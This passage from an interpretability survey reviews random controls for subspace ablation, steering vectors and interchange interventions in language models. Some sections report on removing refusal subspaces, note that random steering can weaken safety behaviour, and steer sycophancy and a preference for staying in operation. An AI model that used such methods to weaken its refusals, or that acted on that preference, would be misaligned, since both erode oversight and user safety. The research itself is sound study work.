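The character-count subspace of Gurnee and colleagues is also small. Removing it at a single early layer had a large effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku's prediction error only when the next token was a line break. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to break the line when the next word won't fit, and it can infer the width only from earlier lines.

The result supports selectivity as well as specificity, but an average over all other tokens could hide damage to a rarely used ability, such as aligning the columns of a table.

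Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count. In a prompt whose last line held 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Doing this within a six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This shows that the prediction depends on the component's value, whereas removal can show that a prediction gets worse without the component.

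Sharma and colleagues learned planes for five categories of forbidden request. In Llama-3-8B and two other models, removing these planes had a much larger effect than removing random planes, but the effect was not selective. The researchers instructed each model to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY and measured a margin, the log probability of REFUSE minus that of COMPLY. The table shows how far removing a plane moved this margin, averaged over the last 12 layers.

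| Model | Own category | Other categories, average | Most affected other category | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

Removing a learned plane moved the margin for its own category 147 to 319 times as far as removing a random one. An appendix to the study gives a wider range, 24 to 319, and the ratio varies greatly between layers, falling to 11 at one layer of Mistral. The study used 15 random planes at each layer, so the smallest possible p-value for a single layer is 1/16, or about 0.06. With so wide a gap, the number of random planes matters less than the difference in how much of the activation each removal deletes.

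In all three models, removing a category's plane affected some other category at least as much as its own. The same happened with a second set of harmful requests. Removing Gemma's plane for sexual content lowered the refusal margin by 4.23 for sexual content and by 3.74 to 4.01 for the seven other categories.

Changing the rank did not solve the problem. At one layer of Gemma, removing a single direction per category moved the margin by 2.1 for that category and 1.2 for the others. Removing planes moved it by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing rank-3 subspaces moved it by 4.2 and 5.1, so the third dimension increased only the side effects. Weakening the removal reduced both the intended effect and the side effects.

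### When the control does damage too

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested removal in networks trained on small tasks with exactly known answers. In Parity, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the network must output at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the bracket task, Dyck, it must output how many brackets are open. Jiang found the directions by iterative nullspace projection and measured the damage as

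relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance accuracy),

which is 0 if removal has no effect and 1 if it leaves the network guessing.

In a transformer with 128-dimensional activations, removing 100 learned directions produced a relative drop of 0.93 on the bracket task, but removing 100 random ones produced a drop of 0.59. With 32 directions, the drops were 0.83 and 0.04. The smaller removal gives much clearer evidence because removing random directions barely affects the network's performance. Jiang therefore compares networks on this task at 32 directions, instead of at the point where each search stopped. Even 32 can be too many. In an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, removing 32 learned directions produced a drop of 0.57, and removing 32 random ones produced a drop of 0.28.

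The problem also appeared in Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 768-dimensional activations, which Jiang fine-tuned on each task. Removing 256 random directions, a third of the space, produced a drop of 0.418 on the bracket task. On Parity, removing the same number of random directions produced a drop of only 0.024, compared with 0.71 for the learned ones. Rank and width alone don't determine how much damage a random control does. Parity has two possible answers and the bracket task has eleven, so the bracket task probably depends on finer distinctions that are easier to disrupt.

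Removing a random subspace can also change many answers when a model writes out long solutions, since a small early change may alter the rest of the text. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for subspaces that represent hierarchy, such as the depth of a node in a tree. They tested the model on questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, using only questions it had previously answered correctly. It still answered 52% correctly after they removed the hierarchy subspace, compared with 73% after they removed a random subspace of equal rank. Removing the random subspace therefore caused more than half as many errors as removing the hierarchy subspace.

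Counting only questions first answered correctly exaggerates both losses, because a changed answer can only be worse. In the same test, removing the hierarchy subspace also corrected some wrong answers, so the net loss was smaller. The same selection applies to the random control, so the gap between the two removals is more reliable than either loss alone. On grade-school maths problems selected the same way, the losses were 5.5 and 2.7 points in a reasoning model and 33.8 and 6.2 points in a chat model.

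High-variance directions were a harder test for the hierarchy subspace. When Dawes and colleagues had a model trace paths through small trees, removing the six-dimensional hierarchy subspace reduced accuracy about as much as removing the top six principal components of the activations across the model's whole chain of reasoning. Removing the top six components of the activations at the tree nodes reduced it slightly more. These controls aren't fully separate from the hierarchy subspace, which the researchers had built inside the top ten components of the node activations. Any two six-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space share at least two dimensions. The comparison shows that the hierarchy subspace is important, but not that it is more important than the model's other dominant directions.

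### Matching the size of the change exactly

A rank-matched control usually changes the activation by a different amount from the learned removal. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, avoided this problem in a study of whole blocks instead of subspaces. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence through a running state. The researchers replaced a block's output x with its average x̄ over a set of reference images. This changes the residual stream by

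Δ = x̄ − x.

The control added the same change with its entries shuffled, using the same shuffle for all images and tokens. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same place, but points in a different direction. Any extra damage from the original change therefore reflects what the block computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, replacing one block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly as much, with an average difference of −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to 0.016). The location of the change mattered more. For changes of about equal size relative to the residual stream, disturbing one attention block lowered accuracy by 0.58 points, while disturbing one Mamba block lowered it by 0.08.

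The test did detect an effect of content in DeiT-Small, an image classifier with only attention blocks, where the original change was worse than the shuffled one by up to 4.2 points. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because changes to single MambaVision blocks do little damage. Relative to total damage, MambaVision's content effects on accuracy were similar to those in Swin-T, another attention-only model, and much smaller than those in DeiT-Small.

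The blocks' content does matter. When Kousar and Zia replaced all the attention blocks at once, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that kept the alignment between blocks. For the Mamba blocks, the figures were 3.9 and 1.8. The blocks can apparently compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time underestimates their contribution. Other subspaces may compensate for a learned subspace in the same way. If so, a result no worse than the control shows only that the network can do without that subspace while the others remain.

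Relying on a single control draw could also have misled the researchers. With one shuffle, three blocks in the largest MambaVision model appeared to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points, but with ten shuffles those estimates fell to between 0.00 and 0.09.

### Frozen and retrained probes

A drop in a model's accuracy doesn't show whether removing a subspace has deleted the information. Researchers can check with a probe, but the result depends on when they train it. They can train it on the original activations and test it unchanged on the altered ones (a frozen probe), or train and test it on altered activations (a retrained probe).

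Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used both kinds to examine a technique meant to improve mathematical reasoning across languages by suppressing the part of the activation associated with the input language. Using the same maths problems in eleven languages, they estimated one language subspace from the main directions along which the languages' average activations differ, and another from the directions along which activations move most consistently when a problem's language changes.

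At middle layers chosen in advance, the researchers removed ten directions found by the first method. The frozen probe's accuracy at identifying the language fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the four models, and to 95% in the fourth. Removing ten random directions left it at 100%. But the retrained probe was more than 99.7% accurate at every layer, rank and strength they tested, whichever method supplied the language subspace. The drop in the frozen probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the removal deleted the models' representation of language.

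Even the frozen-probe result is less specific to language than the random control suggests. Punglia and colleagues also removed the main directions of variance in the activations, which they found without using language labels, and this greatly reduced the frozen probe's accuracy in the same three models. The probe had learned to use prominent directions, so removing them disrupted it whether or not they had much to do with language.

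Jiang uses a two-dimensional example to explain how the two probes can disagree. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the original probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate gives h′ = (0, y). The frozen probe fails, but a retrained probe recovers y perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's performance collapses if its later layers use the first coordinate, even though h′ still contains y, but doesn't change if they use the second.

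Jiang found both patterns in trained networks. After Jiang removed a single probe direction, a retrained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs, so the removal had not erased the information. On the bracket task, the networks still lost close to a third of their accuracy. This damage was specific to the probe's direction, and high variance alone does not explain it. When Jiang removed random directions along which the activations varied by a similar amount, to within 20%, the relative drop in accuracy never exceeded 0.004.

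Subtracting only a fraction of the component can't erase linear information, even in principle. The component shrinks but doesn't reach zero, so a retrained probe can compensate with larger weights.

Punglia and colleagues then edited activations while Qwen2.5-7B generated answers to maths problems. Without any edit, 62.8% of its answers were correct, 99.8% were in the language of the question, and 62.6% were both. The edit that gave the highest accuracy raised it to 65.8%, but only 80.6% of answers were in the language of the question and 53.8% were both. A simpler edit, which removed a single direction, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the language of the question from 62.6% to 64.2%.

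The researchers also switched the worked examples in the prompt to English or Chinese without editing the activations. Accuracy rose by a similar amount, and most answers were no longer in the language of the question. The gain from editing activations may therefore come from moving the model towards a language in which it reasons better.

### Erasure and necessity

Researchers who claim to have erased information need to show that a retrained probe can no longer recover it. Doing better than a random subspace is not enough, as the language study shows. Chance-level accuracy rules out only information that the probe can detect. Linear probes may miss information encoded nonlinearly, and Jiang notes that blocking one type of nonlinear classifier need not block another. The result also applies only to the layer and token position tested, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

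A claim that information was necessary requires both erasure and a drop in performance larger than the control's. If the information is still present, an unchanged output doesn't show that the network can do without it. In Jiang's experiments on Parity and on a task that involves combining permutations, removing one probe direction reduced relative accuracy by less than 5%, which misleadingly suggested that the networks hardly used what the probe had found. Removing the larger subspaces from repeated projection reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%.

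Many of these larger removals were still incomplete because the search reached its limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. The drops show that the networks depended heavily on the removed directions, but they don't measure the effect of losing all the linear information. In the pretrained models, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, and Jiang treats the drops there as lower bounds.

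One run gave the opposite result. In a Mamba network trained on Parity, removing 23 directions reduced a retrained probe's accuracy to 0.514 (chance is 0.5), but the network still solved the task. This is good evidence that the network did not need the answer in linear form at that layer, though it may have kept it in a nonlinear form.

A subspace may be necessary for an effect for reasons that have little to do with the concept under study. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four language models towards or away from risk-taking and measured how the models' questionnaire answers changed. They suspected that the steering vectors worked partly through shortcuts, such as a tendency to give large numbers or to agree with items. They therefore removed twelve shortcut directions from the activations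 at every layer and token position, and calculated retention, the steering effect after removal divided by the effect before it.

When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the shortcut directions, median retention was −0.11, meaning that the steering effect disappeared and slightly reversed, compared with 0.99 when they removed twelve random directions. The difference is clear, but removing the shortcut directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may have disrupted the models' ability to answer a questionnaire at all. The researchers also removed the same directions from the steering vectors alone, leaving the models' own activations intact. The vectors that changed questionnaire answers then kept about 65% of their effect.

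## Adding a direction: steering vectors against random vectors

In steering experiments, a learned vector usually has a much larger effect than a random vector of the same length. But random vectors sometimes have effects too, and a steering vector that outperforms them may still work through something other than the concept it is named after.

### Building the vector and its control

Contrastive activation addition starts from pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as the same question followed by a flattering answer and by a frank one. Researchers record the activation at the answer in both texts, h⁺ and h⁻, and average the differences over N pairs:

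v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).

Anything the two texts share, such as the subject of the question, cancels in the difference. Averaging over the pairs shrinks differences that vary randomly, more so as N grows, and keeps the behaviour and anything else that consistently accompanies it in the examples.

For the control, researchers make an isotropic draw g and rescale it to the length of v:

r = (‖v‖ / ‖g‖) g.

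They then add αr to the activation in place of αv, using the same coefficient α, layer and token positions.

### A clear win over three controls

*How Far Can You Steer?* tested seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours included sycophancy (siding with the user's stated opinion), refusal, hallucination and a preference for staying in operation. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The score was that answer's probability divided by the combined probability of both answers.

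The experiment used separate questions for each stage. The steering vectors came from the first set, and the best layer was chosen on a second. The chosen coefficient gave the largest gain among those that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. This produced 109 distinct settings, some meant to strengthen a behaviour and some to weaken it. On a third set of questions, the score moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). The average on the second set was 0.125, so choosing the best settings barely inflated the result.

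At each setting, the study compared the steering vector with 20 length-matched, 20 label-shuffled and 20 disturbance-matched vectors. Label shuffling swapped the two texts in each pair with probability one half before averaging. Disturbance matching, as in *STEERCHECK*, adjusted the length of each random vector to match the steering vector's disturbance, here to within 10% on 48 unrelated prompts. It found a matching length in 94.7% of attempts overall, but in only 82% for Mistral.

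| Control | Mean gain, range over the four models | Settings in which the steering vector exceeded the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Length-matched random | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Disturbance-matched random | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

For small steps, the mean gain from random vectors would be about zero even if individual vectors had large effects, because a vector and its opposite are equally likely and have opposite effects. The same is true of label shuffling, because swapping the labels in every pair reverses the vector. The last column is better evidence than the means because it accounts for the spread of the controls.

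By that measure, label shuffling was the hardest control to beat. In Llama 3.1, the steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile in only 17 of 32 settings. A likely reason is that shuffled vectors contain far more of the real direction, v, than isotropic vectors in 4,096 dimensions do. The swaps rarely balance exactly, so a little of v remains with a random sign, and rescaling the short shuffled vector to full length magnifies it.

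Twenty draws per family are too few to establish the result for any single setting, because p can't fall below about 0.048. The 97.5th percentile of 20 values, as software usually calculates it, lies between the largest and the second largest, so a vector with no special effect would exceed it 5–10% of the time. That would account for about 5 to 10 of the 109 settings, far fewer than the 79 observed. The overall result is convincing, although the settings aren't independent, since many share a vector and test questions. *How Far Can You Steer?* treats the percentile counts as descriptive and doesn't claim statistical significance for them.

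The steering vectors were specific, but they also affected more than the intended behaviour. The 3-point limit didn't cover grade-school maths problems, and at the settings chosen under that limit, accuracy on them fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. The test had only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 settings. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, also rose by 6.6% on average.

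The random vectors were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they were added at the layer and strength that suited the steering vector, with no separate search for settings that suited them.

### When random vectors have an effect

Language is a convenient behaviour for testing random vectors because it is easy to see whether a model has switched from Chinese to English. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran such tests on seven models from four families. At each layer, Srivastav computed 150 principal components of the activations and chose the one that best separated two languages. Steering moved the activation along this component, and the control moved it equally far in a random direction.

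In Qwen 3.5-2B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, the random vectors had very little effect. At one layer, steering from English towards Chinese produced text in which 99.4% of characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the random control. Steering from Chinese towards English reduced the share of Chinese in the model's replies from 89% to 0.1%, while a random vector reduced it to 86.6%.

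Some of the larger Qwen models, however, drifted substantially towards English when Srivastav added random vectors, though the language vector still had a stronger effect. English may be a fallback for these models. In Qwen 3.5-2B, removing the language component at the last layer reduced the Chinese share from 89% to 17.6%, even though removal doesn't push the activation towards English. In all eight tests that paired English with another language, steering towards English also worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it.

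A random control can therefore have almost no effect in one direction and a sizeable effect in the other. If disturbance alone tends to produce English, a vector that turns Chinese into English has to beat a higher baseline than one that does the reverse. The measure may add to the difference because it uses the share of Chinese characters, so garbled text in Latin letters also counts as a move to English.

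Random vectors can also do better when they are chosen with the same search as the learned ones. Kirtane and Huang (2026) tested this in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* using MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages. They gave Llama-3.1-8B six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. Their steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations on text in that language and on the same text in English.

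Kirtane and Huang tried each vector at six layers, four strengths and four choices of token positions on validation questions. They kept the best combination, or left the model unsteered if none helped. They rescaled the control vectors to the length of the language's own vector and ran the same search on them. The controls included random vectors and vectors for other languages, which they chose by similarity to the language's own.

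| Vector added | Average accuracy over 12 languages |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01% |
| Vector of the least similar language | 62.10% |
| Random vector, average of three draws | 62.43% |
| Vector of the most similar language | 63.59% |
| The language's own vector | 65.87% |

Steering with a language's own vector raised accuracy by 4.86 points over no steering but by only 3.44 points over a random vector, so nearly 30% of the apparent gain didn't depend on using the right vector. The language's own vector beat the random ones in ten of the twelve languages. It tied in Spanish and lost in Japanese, where the search had found no helpful setting and left the model unsteered. A dissimilar language's vector did no better than a random one, even though it came from real text.

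It is unclear whether the random vectors helped. A setting that was just lucky on the validation questions shouldn't help on new ones, so disturbing the English examples may have had some real benefit. But the accuracies are all multiples of 1/84, which suggests 84 test questions per language. The random vectors' gain of 1.42 points would then be about 14 questions out of 1,008, and with only three draws it could easily be noise.

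Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, went much further than a search over a few strengths. They trained the model's steering strength to depend on the activation:

h′ = h + (c·h + b)v,

where v is a fixed direction and the vector c and number b are learned separately at each layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and 3,584-dimensional activations, this means training about 100,000 numbers. The training set for each task was ten prompts with model answers. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 11 tasks, such as writing code in C++ and reasoning step by step without instructions to do so.

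| Direction | Fixed strength | Strength set by context |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Random | 32.0% | 72.4% |

A random direction with a trained strength beat a learned direction with a fixed strength, but the learned direction won in all three Llama models, scoring 74.4% against 65.6% in the largest. Even so, the random direction did surprisingly well and was competitive with the learned direction on six of the 11 tasks. Steering a single neuron at each layer worked about as well as steering along a random direction.

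Although the direction was random, the trained strength determined when to add the vector, when to subtract it and by how much. The fair comparison therefore gives both directions the same training. The learned direction still led by 14 points in that comparison, so these results don't show that a direction's orientation is unimportant. With a fixed strength it had led by 33 points, so a large part of its advantage disappeared once training could adapt the strength to each input.

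Random directions also carry some information about concepts. Hsu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect each concept from the activation's position along a single direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, random directions gave an average accuracy of 66%, compared with 96% for learned directions and about 50% for guessing. Texts with and without a concept differ along many directions, and a random direction overlaps slightly with each of them. Hsu and colleagues also observed that random steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so researchers shouldn't assume that a random control is harmless.

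### Vectors for another task

A steering vector may outperform random vectors because it is typical of the model's own activations, regardless of the task it came from. To check this, researchers can compare it with vectors of the same norm that come from real activations but have a different meaning.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* made this comparison with function vectors, a kind of steering vector for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. For English-to-Spanish translation, for instance, the prompt contained ten English words with their translations and then a new word, and a shuffled version paired the words with the wrong translations. The function vector was built from the outputs of attention heads that help the model on shuffled prompts, averaged over prompts with correct examples. Adding it to the model's activations on a shuffled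 prompt should restore the model's ability to do the task.

The study measured how much each vector raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. It then divided this by the gain from replacing the activation with its value from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. A score of 1 means that the vector did as well as this repeated replacement. The study compared each function vector with four others of equal length:

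- the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled versions of the same prompt
- an average of such differences over other prompts
- the function vector of another task
- a random vector

In Llama, only the translation vector had a large effect (0.824). Qwen had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. Its past-tense vector scored 0.544, higher than the random vector but lower than the three structured alternatives (0.612 to 0.665), which included the function vector of a different task. The past-tense vector may therefore have supplied something more general that it shares with the structured alternatives, such as a signal to follow the pattern in the examples.

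The vectors worked in both models, but not by recreating the state that the model normally reaches at the chosen layer. They were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical change in activation between a shuffled prompt and a correct one. Scaled down to that length, they scored 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Replacing the activation at that layer alone with its value from the correct prompt also had almost no effect.

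In another experiment from the same study, steering did change a meaningful state. The researchers trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its position after each one. They then shifted the activation at one written position, within a 16-dimensional subspace, from the average for one position towards the average for another, without changing the prompt text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for an equivalent edit in a random subspace.

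The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the edit merely pushed the model towards a particular answer. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. This is stronger evidence than outperforming a random subspace, because a vector that favoured one answer would do so whatever the next move was.

### Vectors that follow the answer letter

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions, where each answer has a letter. If the behaviour is always option C in the examples, the average difference between activations contains both the behaviour and the letter C. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing the letters after building the vector.

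They used NormBank, a collection of everyday situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. For example, a chef cooking on a boat is expected, while an engineer doing so is taboo. They built vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. They then tested the same vectors on questions in which A meant expected and C meant taboo. A vector that represents "expected" should now steer the model towards A, while one that represents the letter C should still steer it towards C.

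With the original letters, steering raised the log odds of the target answer by 4.63 more than random vectors of equal length did, a difference of about 100 times in the odds. After Gao and colleagues swapped A and C, the effect on the intended meaning fell to 0.02, while the effect on the original letter was still 3.19. Across all five alternative arrangements of the letters, the effect on the meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, and the effect on the letter ranged from 3.00 to 4.13.

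The value of 0.02 is an average over four models and three pairs of meanings, so individual vectors may still have affected the meaning. For vectors that point from taboo to expected, exchanging A and C makes the two effects exact opposites, because the two letters have swapped meanings. Such a vector now pushes the model towards "taboo" if it still favours C.

A random control can't detect this problem. A random vector is no more likely to align with the letter C than with the idea of an expected behaviour, so it has little effect on either. Label shuffling doesn't help, because swapping the texts in a pair removes both the letter and the meaning. To separate the two, researchers have to change the letters while keeping the vector fixed.

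In each model, Gao and colleagues then found between 4 and 16 directions along which small changes most affected the choice between letters. The part of the steering vector inside the subspace spanned by these directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters. The rest of the vector kept 1.0%. Even random vectors inside this subspace, with the same length as the steering vector's part, had less than a twentieth of that part's effect. However, the steering vector's effect still followed the letter more than the meaning.

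The letter seems to enter the vector when the model reads the answer options. Gao and colleagues also built vectors from activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and its options. These vectors had almost no effect on the letters, but they also lost most of the already small effect on the meaning. This suggests that using the earlier position removed the letter without revealing a strong vector for the concept.

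The pattern depends on the model and the task. When Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter, while the other three models still followed the letter. On a set of questions about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, steering averaged over the four models followed the meaning more under every arrangement.

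Written answers provide another check because they contain no option letters. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but didn't make refusals more common in written answers. The sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy in multiple-choice answers and increased it in written answers.

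*How Far Can You Steer?* found similar disagreements in its four models when an AI judge scored their written answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy rose as expected, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Positive steering for refusal slightly lowered the refusal score. Steering for hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions, although negative steering was supposed to lower it. The vectors for all three behaviours came from the experiment in which steering clearly beat the random controls.

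### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that does represent the named concept may not be the only one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that a model's behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. For small steps, adding αv to the activation changes the logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each logit responds to each activation coordinate. Suppose that n is a direction to which no logit responds, so that Jn = 0. Then

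J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv.

The vectors v, v + n, v + 2n, v + 3n and so on all have the same effect, although they point in different directions.

The argument is exact only under this linear approximation, and it requires directions that have no effect on the output. These are not guaranteed to exist, because a model has many more logits than activation coordinates. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so n would have to leave the output unchanged on every prompt. A weaker version, in which many directions have very little effect on the output, is more plausible. The study estimated that about 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B are inactive, but it based this on how little the activations vary along them, which does not show how much a push in those directions would change the output.

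The main experiment covered five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. It compared steering with v against steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers scored the trait in the resulting texts, and the average difference in scores was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. By convention, a difference below 0.2 is negligible.

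This test is mild, because a vector of length 1 may be very short compared with v. The study's logit experiment, described earlier, used perpendicular vectors as long as v. Adding one shifted Llama's logits 54–84% as much as steering with v had, and Qwen's 85–105% as much, so the outputs were far from identical. The evidence supports the more limited conclusion that many different vectors can produce similar scores for a trait.

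Subspace specificity in steering means that the steering vector v contains an effective component, but v need not be the one direction in which the model represents, say, politeness. Suppose that a random vector r, as long as v, has almost no effect on politeness. If effects add up, v + r changes politeness about as much as v does. But r is almost perpendicular to v, so v + r points about 45 degrees away from v. Other random vectors with almost no effect can take the place of r, which gives a large family of vectors that work about as well as v.

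The effective component is better defined than the whole vector. Under the linear approximation, v can be split into a part n, which has no effect on the output, and a part a, which is perpendicular to every direction that has no effect. Any vector with exactly the same effect on all the logits must contain the same a. The experiment of Gao and colleagues is a rough example, at least for the choice between letters, because a component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced nearly all of the effect.

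This limits what researchers can learn by comparing the directions of two steering vectors. If two vectors of equal length shared the effective 15.4% and had perpendicular remainders, their cosine would be 0.154, even though they had almost the same effect. Two vectors could also have a high cosine because they share an ineffective part. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the cosine between the vectors for two behaviours only weakly predicted how steering one would change the other, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The correlation between the absolute cosine and the size of the change was 0.04.

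## Swapping a subspace between two inputs

A steering vector is the same for every input, so researchers usually predict only which way the output will move. An interchange intervention replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from a second input, so researchers can use the hypothesis under test to predict a particular answer.

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complete sentences such as "The maximum of 3 and 10 is", and copied in activations from a run with the numbers 60 and 10. The model should answer 60 if the copied activations held the value of the larger number, and 3 if they held its position, since 3 comes first in the sentence being completed. When the swap changed the answer, the model gave 3.

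### Distributed alignment search

Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, to find the part of an activation that carries such a variable.

1. Collect pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and write down the answer that the hypothesis predicts for the base after the swap.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activation space. The first k rotated axes span the candidate subspace.
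3. Run the model on the base, but replace the component in the subspace by its value from the source.
4. Compute a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the predicted answer a high probability. Adjust the rotation to reduce the loss, leaving the model's own weights unchanged, and repeat steps 3 and 4 over many pairs.
5. Test the subspace on new pairs. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

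Even at rank 1, a search for a subspace in Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream adjusts 3,584 numbers to make the swap succeed. This gives the resulting subspace a large advantage over a random one, which is not fitted.

### Subspaces from another task

A subspace for interchange can also come from methods other than DAS. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, found one without running any swaps. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. From the layer-30 activations for 34 relations, they calculated which directions varied together with the target answers. Between 68 and 73 of the 4,096 dimensions accounted for 98% of this shared variation.

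They then ran the model on one relation and copied in the subspace component from a run on another relation involving the same entity. The swap succeeded if the model's answer matched the second relation.

| Subspace swapped | Answers that followed the second relation |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Learned | 58.8% |
| Random, equal rank | 2.3% |
| From an unrelated task, equal rank | 3.3% |

The random control is weak because 73 random directions contain on average only 1.8% of the squared distance between the two activations. The cross-task control tests another explanation, that swapping any subspace the model uses for some task would redirect its answer. The 3.3% result counts against this explanation. But the two activations may differ little within an unrelated task's subspace, so this swap may also have moved the activation only slightly.

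A control that swaps all the dimensions outside the learned subspace avoids the problem of a small intervention. Tang and colleagues corrupted the examples in the prompt, for instance by shuffling their labels, and copied in activations from a run with intact examples. Accuracy was 40.0% without copying and 65.5% when they copied the whole activation. Copying only the 73 learned dimensions raised it to 60.5%, while copying the other 4,023 left it at 40.0%. The number of dimensions replaced therefore doesn't explain the effect.

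It is less clear what the subspace contains. Layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the second run concerned the same entity, so the copied component may have held the answer itself instead of the relation. A source run on a different entity would distinguish the two. For example, the component could be copied from a prompt about France's capital into a run that asks about Japan. An answer of Tokyo would mean the component carries the relation, while Paris would mean it carries the answer.

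### When a random swap scores 0.583

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* used DAS to study how models separate what is true in different contexts, such as when a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. It trained subspaces in Qwen2.5-3B so that swapping them would make the model give the colour from the painting, and tested them on new examples. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the random score and a perfect score each subspace closed.

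| Subspace swapped | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random, rank 1 | 0.583 | 0% |
| Difference of means, rank 1 | 0.583 | 0% |
| DAS, rank 1 | 0.883 | 72% |
| DAS, rank 2 | 0.967 | 92% |
| DAS, rank 4 | 1.000 | 100% |

The difference of means does no better than a random direction, but without the random control it would appear to control the answer more than half the time. For the same reason, the evidence for the rank-1 DAS subspace is its margin of 0.300 over random directions, not its score of 0.883. That score is below the rank-1 DAS average over three seeds, which was 0.96, compared with 0.56 for random directions.

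The study attributes the high floor to leakage, meaning that a swap along any direction transfers some of the painting's colour. But in another of its experiments, random subspaces of rank 8 scored only 0.28 to 0.38, although swapping eight directions should leak more than swapping one. The floor may therefore depend mainly on the test items and the scoring. Whatever its cause, the floor is a part of the score that can't be credited to the learned subspace.

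The same study shows that a single random draw can mislead. In a steering experiment, three random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.57 under the same protocol. With 20 draws, the random scores spanned 0.16 to 0.58, and the steering vector's 0.48 fell inside that range. If the only control had been the draw that scored 0.02, the steering vector would have looked very effective.

The margin over a random subspace still includes whatever the search contributed. To check whether the subspaces held something general, the study trained them on one kind of context, such as hypothetical statements, and applied them unchanged to others, such as beliefs and past events. It measured the result as

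transfer = (score on other contexts − random score) / (score on the training context − random score),

which is 0 for a subspace no better than random and 1 for perfect transfer. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. A subspace that merely exploited the wording of one kind of sentence would be unlikely to transfer this well.

Another test measured behavioural selectivity. The prompt gave the rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen, swapping a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed who received the object. This is highly selective, but it suggests that the swap altered the colour word the model was about to produce rather than the information it reasoned from. In Falcon3, the equivalent swap changed the recipient 49% of the time.

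### A route the network leaves unused

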